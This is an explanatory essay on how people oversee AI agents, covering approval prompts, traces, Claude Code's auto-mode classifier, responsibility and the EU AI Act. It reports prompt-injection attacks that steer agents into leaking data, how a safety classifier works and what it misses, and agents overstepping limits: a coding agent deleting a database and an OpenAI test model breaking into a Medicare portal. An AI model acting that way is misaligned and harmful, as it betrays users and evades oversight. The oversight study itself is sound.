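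They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, they argue, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They are right that authorising such actions is harder. But a few months of users' complaints cannot show whether people are declining permanently or still learning a new job, and agents are changing too quickly for anyone to be sure.

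### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both inattention and loss of skill. The most immediate is deliberate friction, which makes people think before they approve something. An overseer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's, choose between several options, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. With rotation, people switch between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. In skill practice, people regularly do the underlying work unaided, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift.

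The paper tests none of these remedies, and calls on other researchers to design and evaluate them. Some have support from other settings. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched one of three simulated flight tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. People performed no worse when they took a task back, and automating one task sometimes helped them with the others. These results mildly support rotation, but each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget a skill.

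Supporters of friction acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much. Friction also takes time, and a shop clerk who had to justify all 40 large refunds in writing might soon paste the same sentence into each one. Experiments on approval prompts and traces have begun to examine what helps people catch agents' errors.

The shop could combine all three remedies by picking 50 of the 1,000 requests at random each week and having the clerk decide them before seeing what the agent would do (these figures are also invented). At two minutes each, this would take her only 100 minutes. She would keep some practice with ordinary cases, and a new clerk would get some for the first time. The agent could not influence her first judgement, and wherever the two disagreed, the shop would learn that one of them had made a mistake.

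Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. If the clerk missed two planted refunds in a week, the shop could give her a break or more training. Planted errors would also give her something to find, since real ones are rare. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The shop could reduce that risk by telling the clerk that it plants errors and revealing each one afterwards, so that she doesn't count them against the agent.

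Monitoring how attentively a clerk reviews an agent's requests has problems, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. It is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge her performance or to blame her when the agent makes a mistake. Measures also stop working once people aim for them. If the shop treats very quick approvals as a sign of inattention, a clerk can leave each request open for a minute before approving it unread.

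## Do approval prompts, activity logs and automated checks catch errors?

A clerk may keep a refund request open for a minute and still be unable to tell whether the refund is right if the screen doesn't show her enough information. Agent products mostly use some combination of approval prompts, activity logs and automated checks to reveal errors.

With an approval prompt, the user has to judge one action in a few seconds, often from a single line of text and in the middle of other work. An activity log, or trace, lists the agent's steps, the tools it used and the reasons it gave. The user can see the whole job but has to find any mistakes herself. An automated check is a separate program that examines each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. It usually runs without the user's involvement, but someone has to decide what it should block and take over when the agent gets stuck.

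### Reading a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants ran several tasks at once and followed them using the agent's ordinary display of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the display long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not on the official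 website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with clickable citations, and a specification listing the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. But each display came with its own tasks, so some of the gap may be due to some tasks being easier to check. People also took longest with the specification.

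In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, which is not a meaningful difference. When they spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, but with so few people this difference could be chance. When they missed an error, their average confidence in their judgement was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

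The detailed figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. Accuracy was higher with the new display only because people wrongly rejected two correct answers when using the old one. The new display may still have saved time.

### Why a reasonable process misleads people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had used a sensible method. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A sensible method is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can still carry out a step badly. For the aquarium question, the correct method is to look up both prices, multiply by four visits and subtract, but the result is wrong if one of the prices is a guess.

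The refund agent's misread dates would look just as sensible in a trace, because the agent followed the right steps each time. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently. But participants felt lost when the specification left the process out, and they went back to the original trace most often when using it.

People also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The new display could also repeat the agent's mistakes. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers marked that requirement with a green tick, as an automatic version might. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence but did not test this.

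Several participants wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and what else it could have chosen. This would help with the courier's dates, because a clerk who reads only "delivered 3 April" has no reason to question it. If she also saw a note that the date could mean 4 March, she would check the courier's website.

A larger experiment found similar overconfidence among people checking code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build small programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. One was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds.

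Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 of these the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. To expose the refund defect, they needed to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total was zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise it.

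The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality, yet one participant still assumed that a program that passed them was correct. A failed test made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came between the failure and the task. Only six people had a correct program in between, so the result is tentative. If it holds, anyone who plants errors to keep reviewers attentive would have to plant them often.

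### What people see when they approve an action

An approval prompt avoids the problem of a long trace by showing one action at a time, but that action may look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

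Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
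| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. People became slightly more suspicious of all requests, but approvals of unsafe ones fell by 31 percentage points from the first version of the prompt to the last, while refusals of harmless ones rose by only six. It is less certain that arranging the facts differently helped, and the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had nothing else to do and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. At work, unsafe requests are much rarer and people have other tasks to think about.

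They also see far more prompts, which can lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts because there are so many. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 users of AI agents described their habits before a new permission system was tested. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

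One possible remedy is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second had a model review them, and a third wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

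About 60% of the unrequested actions went through in the group with rules, compared with about 40% with individual approval and 46% with automated review. The people writing rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so they still saw prompts, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, so fewer prompts alone did not make people more careful. However, the three arrangements differed in several ways, so the result does not show that rules are generally a bad idea. A "never" rule would have blocked the action without needing anyone's attention.

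### The Claude Code experiment

The largest comparison between people and an automated check comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped asking most users to approve each action. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews each action instead and either allows or blocks it.

Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, and the figure does not prove that users were careless. It does not prove that they trusted the agent either, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Anthropic's better evidence of inattention is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to say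 no.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

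Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers missed most dangerous commands, because they were already missing about five out of six early on.

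Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused just six of those. They did worse on the commands it missed than on the ones it caught, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's earlier engineering report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes how most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the current project, which the user can usually reverse. It also follows the user's permission rules, except for very broad ones that would let any program run.

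The classifier examines everything else, such as shell commands and requests to outside services. A fast filter first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it. The model compares the action with a list of things to block, such as mass deletion or sending data outside the company, then checks for exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for instance, does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

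For this decision the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the result. People reading traces were misled in part by how reasonable the agent made its process sound. Anthropic also removes what the agent's tools returned, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions.

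The same design prevents it from catching some errors. A similar classifier at the refund shop would receive the instruction to refund late deliveries and the $30 payment, but not the courier's date, so it would allow the payment. Such a classifier is meant to stop dangerous or unauthorised actions, and a mistaken refund is neither. To catch that mistake, the shop would need a different check, such as looking up the delivery date in a second source.

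When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The agent may also ask the user directly for permission. If no user is present, the agent stops.

Sending most blocks back to the agent makes sense because many of them will be false alarms. In the engineering report's test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), then at the 89% detection rate the classifier would stop about nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of 10,000. If each block produced a prompt, users would soon learn that most warnings are false alarms.

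The agent may find another route to the same harmful result, but the classifier reviews the second attempt too. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier correctly blocked it.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in longer sessions without interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a destructive command would not have harmed them, and some may have cared mainly about finishing. People working on their own projects might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

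A more serious gap is that Anthropic's account omits the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they refused. Without it, the 13.6% of dangerous commands they caught is hard to interpret, because someone who refused one command in seven at random would catch about 14%. The testers probably did better than that, since users in general refuse only 3% of prompts, but the 3% comes from different people doing different work. The nearest experimental figure for false alarms is from Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers refused 8.3% of harmless requests when they saw a short description. The volunteers also refused 45% of unsafe requests, which suggests that people can catch more than 13.6%, but they were only reviewing requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to write code.

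The classifier's 89% may also overstate its performance, because the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. In a harder test in the engineering report, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That version also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

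Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The programmer Simon Willison responded the day after the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent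 confirmation and describes an attack that might still work. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks like ordinary setup, but the program it runs secretly steals data.

Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Where practical, this is the sounder approach, because it does not depend on a person or classifier recognising a bad command. Where an agent needs such access, Anthropic's study is good evidence that the usual approval prompt offers little protection. It is weaker evidence about how well people could review actions if they saw fewer of them and had better information. Yan's automated reviewer did no better than people, so the result for one well-developed classifier does not apply to all classifiers.

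### Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

The 39% rejection rate suggests that plans may be a better place for human review, though it does not show that people reject the right plans. Users read a plan before the work begins, when they still have the goal in mind, and they have only one to read. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, oversight began as early as setting up the agent and planning the work.

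*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

Editing helped with one flawed plan, which put two currency transactions into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it never completed the task without editing. When users could edit the plan, between 10% and 13% got the right result, but most did not notice the fault or fix it properly. Users also made good plans worse. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and the success rate fell from about 92% to 78% when users could edit it.

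Being able to edit the plans did not make people significantly better at judging which ones to trust either. Three of the six plans were flawed, and at least 79% of the people who could not edit them trusted each flawed one. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing, which is much the same problem as with the reasonable-looking traces.

Correcting the agent during the work was more useful in one task, a trip to Japan. The agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and letting users step in raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. Users could see the mismatch by comparing the itinerary with the request, but to notice the currency error they had to understand how the agent turned steps into actions.

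The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. Current agents write better plans, so people would have fewer faults to fix and would more often risk making a good plan worse. The results do not contradict Anthropic's figure. Many users probably reject a plan because they want something different, and they are the best judges of what they want. Whether the plan will work is a separate and often technical question.

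### Three months of reviewing logs

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

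The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments made a difference. In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They could also message students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, but the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

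They also disagreed about what counted as an error. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody has to decide how the assistant ought to behave. Two clerks reviewing the refund shop's log would have the same difficulty if the shop had never decided whether crushed packaging counts as damage.

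The study shows what made the tutors' work more bearable, but the researchers did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. The study is still relevant to accuracy because people who think nobody acts on their comments have little reason to read closely.

### Which decisions people review well

People catch errors best when they compare a visible result with something they already know, especially their own wishes. They can tell that an itinerary leaves out a city they asked for, or that a plan would do something they don't want. They are also reasonably good at leaving correct work alone when they only have to accept or reject it. They respond to obvious failures, at least briefly. They make better decisions about an action when the prompt shows its consequences and what the user originally allowed.

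People reviewing approval requests are bad at catching a mistake when it is hidden inside a sensible procedure, when judging it requires technical knowledge they lack, or when it appears among dozens of similar requests that are nearly all fine. Their approval is then poor evidence that an action is safe. A classifier can be much better at spotting dangerous commands, but it may lack the information that would reveal an ordinary mistake.

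The shop's clerk can judge well whether crushed packaging counts as damage, or whether an apology to an injured customer is worded appropriately. She could also review a $240 refund properly if the prompt showed the customer's message, the courier's original record and the promised date together. But she would struggle to find one misread date among 600 log entries. A program could compare the agent's dates with the courier's website for every order and send her only the mismatches.

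## Who is accountable for what an autonomous system does

Even if a program checks every delivery date, some wrong refunds will get through. Suppose the shop has two customers called Maria Lopez, and one of them writes to say that her $240 lamp arrived broken. The refund agent attaches her claim to the other Maria's account. Because the sum is above $200, the clerk gets an approval prompt that reads "Refund $240 to M. Lopez, damaged lamp". She clicks "approve", and the money goes to the wrong woman. (The case and its figures are invented.)

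Four parties contributed to this. A developer trained the language model. A platform built the refund agent on that model and sells the agent to shops. The shop connected the agent to its payment account and wrote the $200 rule. The clerk approved the payment. People who ask which of them is "responsible" may be asking any of four questions.

### Four senses of responsibility

**Causal responsibility** is about whose actions contributed to the outcome. **Moral blame** is about who deserves criticism for it, which depends on what each person knew and could have done. **Legal liability** is about who must pay compensation or face a penalty. **Answerability** is about who has to explain what happened and respond to the people affected.

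| | Causal responsibility | Moral blame | Legal liability | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, its model confused two customers | Little, unless it hid a known weakness | Depends on its contract with the platform and on product law | To the platform, about the model |
| Platform | Yes, it designed a prompt with no order number | Considerable, if it knew that shared names caused errors | Depends on its contract with the shop | To the shop, about the agent |
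| Shop | Yes, it let the agent prepare payments | Some, if it never tested for this | Almost certainly still owes the first Maria $240 | To both customers |
| Clerk | Yes, she clicked "approve" | Little, because the prompt looked correct | Probably none, since employers usually bear the cost of honest mistakes | To her manager, about what she saw |

All four parties are causally responsible, so causal responsibility does little to settle who is accountable. The shop may owe Maria her money even if nobody there did anything wrong. Accountability requires that someone has to answer for what happened and face some consequence, so it does not depend on finding someone to blame.

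When several organisations are involved, it is easy for none of them to be answerable. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) summarises four barriers to answerability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: the large number of people who work on a system, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Maria could face all four. The shop might tell her that "the system" made an error, the platform might call it a bug in the model, and the developer might point to a contract that excludes such losses.

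### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than buck-passing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with learning machines there may be nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
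2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. People often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or would need an expert whom nobody can afford.
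5. Society cannot do without such machines.

Machines will therefore do more and more things that nobody controls enough to be responsible for. In one of the paper's examples, an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may even have proved that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible. But the elevator learns by trial and error, so some of its errors are part of how it works and cannot be treated as defects.

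The claim about learning applies only partly to today's AI agents. The model inside an agent usually stays the same while the agent works, so a shop can test the same model it will use. However, nobody can predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers, and an agent may act differently as its long-term memory fills up. The claim about supervision applies very well, since the refund agent handles 20 requests a minute.

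The claim that society has no choice but to use autonomous systems is plausible for a rover on Mars, which has to steer around rocks while its operators wait 20 minutes for a radio signal. The claim is much weaker for a shop that uses an agent to pay refunds its staff paid by hand last year.

Critics also reject the idea of control that the argument starts from. A restaurant owner who lets a badly trained dog wander among the tables cannot predict which customer it will bite, but is responsible for the bite because the owner chose to run the risk. Similarly, a manager who knows that an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and turns it on for 1,000 requests a week has chosen to accept about ten mistakes a week. She is responsible for them even if she cannot predict which customers they will affect.

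Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote. He argues that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, that does not guarantee that a particular elevator will make no error. This is true, but responsibility for a risk has never required such a guarantee. In another footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without properly advertising their dangers. That concession closes much of the gap, because it makes somebody answerable for the decision to put the machine into use.

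Part of the gap remains. Suppose the shop tests its agent on thousands of requests, caps the payments and keeps a clerk on hand, and a bizarre failure still sends one customer's address to a stranger. The shop is responsible for having used the agent, but it is hard to say that anyone there deserves much blame for the leak. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look worse than it is. Even if nobody is to blame, the shop can still be held accountable, because the law can require it to compensate the customer without proof of fault and it can be made to explain what happened.

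A shop that could escape responsibility because its agent was unpredictable would also have less reason to buy a predictable one.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

When it is unclear who is responsible, people usually blame someone anyway. Elish argues that blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over what happened. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation instead.

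One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot could not work without their readings. The aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots had primary control and the computer no longer prevented a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

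The cockpit's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

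The official French investigation listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN report did not mention until its second half that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish attributes the blame placed on pilots partly to the rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the software controls. For certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

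The pilots did make a serious mistake, and for most of the fall they could have recovered with a standard manoeuvre. The case shows only that the coverage left out other people who had shaped the situation. Elish also chose famous accidents to explain the idea, so her cases cannot show how often moral crumple zones occur. In her own counterexample, the press blamed the computer after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely in the first days after an accident, before anyone has established the facts.

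The shop's clerk is in a similar position to the pilots, with much less at stake. The log of the Lopez refund would record that she approved it, but probably not that the platform left the order number off the prompt or that the shop gave her 39 other prompts that week. Approvers miss many errors even when they try to catch them, so a manager who reads only the log will tend to blame her for a failure that the platform and the shop made likely.

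### How people divide blame in experiments

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver at the wheel was looking down shortly before the impact. Local police soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

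In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people in general divide blame this way. Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

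The Lopez refund is such a case, because the agent chose the wrong account and the clerk failed to notice. If the result carries over, customers and managers will put too little blame on the agent, and therefore on the companies that built it. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would do the same with cars and be too lenient about unsafe designs. But the result may not carry over, because a fatal crash differs a good deal from a misdirected $240, and a manager, unlike the reader of a short story, has to find out who erred.

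*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on decisions to grant bail, each with 200 people, that measured eight notions of responsibility separately. Participants judged an AI system and a human about equally causally responsible, and about equally to blame, for the same decision. They also expected both to justify their decisions. They assigned more of the responsibility that concerns present and future duties to the human.

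Separating the notions was a good idea, because a single question about "responsibility" would have hidden the difference. The wish for a justification from the AI system is harder to satisfy. A program can produce an explanation, as Replit's coding agent did after it deleted a customer's database, but it may have little to do with the actual cause. The program also bears no consequences if the explanation is wrong, and Maria needs an answer from someone who can refund her.

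Neither experiment involved an agent that acts through tools, and all the participants were outsiders judging a written case. The experiments measured how people assign blame, which can differ from how much blame each party deserves.

### Tracking and tracing

A system's designers have to make sure, before anything goes wrong, that somebody can fairly answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for this. They wrote during a debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They build on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, from whom Matthias also takes the idea of control.

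**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. **Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The shop's reasons are to repay customers who are owed money, avoid paying those who are not, and treat anyone who has been hurt with care. The agent tracks these reasons when it refunds a parcel that really was late, but not when it pays the wrong Maria or handles a message about a cut hand as an ordinary damage claim. An approval prompt does not fix this unless it shows the clerk the relevant facts. A program that pauses payments when one courier's refunds jump can improve tracking even without human involvement in the pause.

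Tracing is harder for the shop because no one involved has everything it requires. The platform's engineers may understand the agent's weaknesses but know nothing about the shop's couriers. The clerk knows the couriers, but nobody has shown her the agent's test results. The owner accepts that the shop is responsible, but bought the agent after a short demonstration.

The shop could fix this by naming one manager to answer for the agent. She would need to read the test results, learn which kinds of request it handles badly, and have the power to change its permissions or switch it off. She would not have to approve any refunds herself, because the theory usefully separates responsibility from constant involvement. One informed decision about the agent's limits would satisfy tracing better than many approvals by someone who does not understand the agent.

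Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and the theory does not specify how much understanding is enough. If a manager signs a form accepting responsibility for a system she has never looked at, the shop has someone to blame, which is how a moral crumple zone begins. Someone still has to test whether the shop can trace an outcome to a person who understood the system.

### What the EU requires of oversight

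Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
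- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene or bring the system safely to a halt

For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

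These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the duties that the law postponed. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, it is 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

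Article 14 would probably never apply to the refund agent, since refunds are not among the listed areas. It would probably apply if the shop used a similar agent to sort applications for a clerk's job.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveys 41 policies of this kind and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green also argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable by putting a person in charge of checking them. A government office can buy a poor algorithm and point to its human overseer, and both the office and the vendor can avoid answering for the harm. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

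The experiments on approval prompts support the first part of this criticism, since people approved many unsafe actions even when they had nothing else to do. It is harder to establish whether oversight rules lead organisations to adopt worse systems. An organisation might have bought the same system without any rule, and then nobody would have been checking it.

There is also a good case for Article 14 itself. It places duties on the company that designs the system, so a prompt that hides the order number could count against the designer as well as the clerk. It mentions automation bias by name, which at least obliges designers to think about it. People can also notice things that no one thought to program, such as a letter from a customer whose case fits no category. And human oversight is only one of the duties on FEDIL's list, which also includes risk management, accuracy and automatic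 logging, so a company cannot lawfully make up for a bad system merely by hiring someone to watch it.

Green's objection is decisive against a rule that only requires a person to be present. Article 14 requires more, but it does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. If regulators accept a training certificate and a stop button as proof of effective oversight, the law will have the effect Green describes. Regulators could avoid this by asking for test results, such as how many planted errors the overseers found.

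### The Medicare breach

All these arrangements depend on somebody knowing that a failure has occurred. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Nobody at the agency knew about the break-in for almost three months.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) describes an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating but did not intend to release. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figures, discovered a way into the non-public part of a portal, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

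TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI notified the agency 84 days after the breach. By its dates, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, on August 11, and another 30 to tell the agency. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

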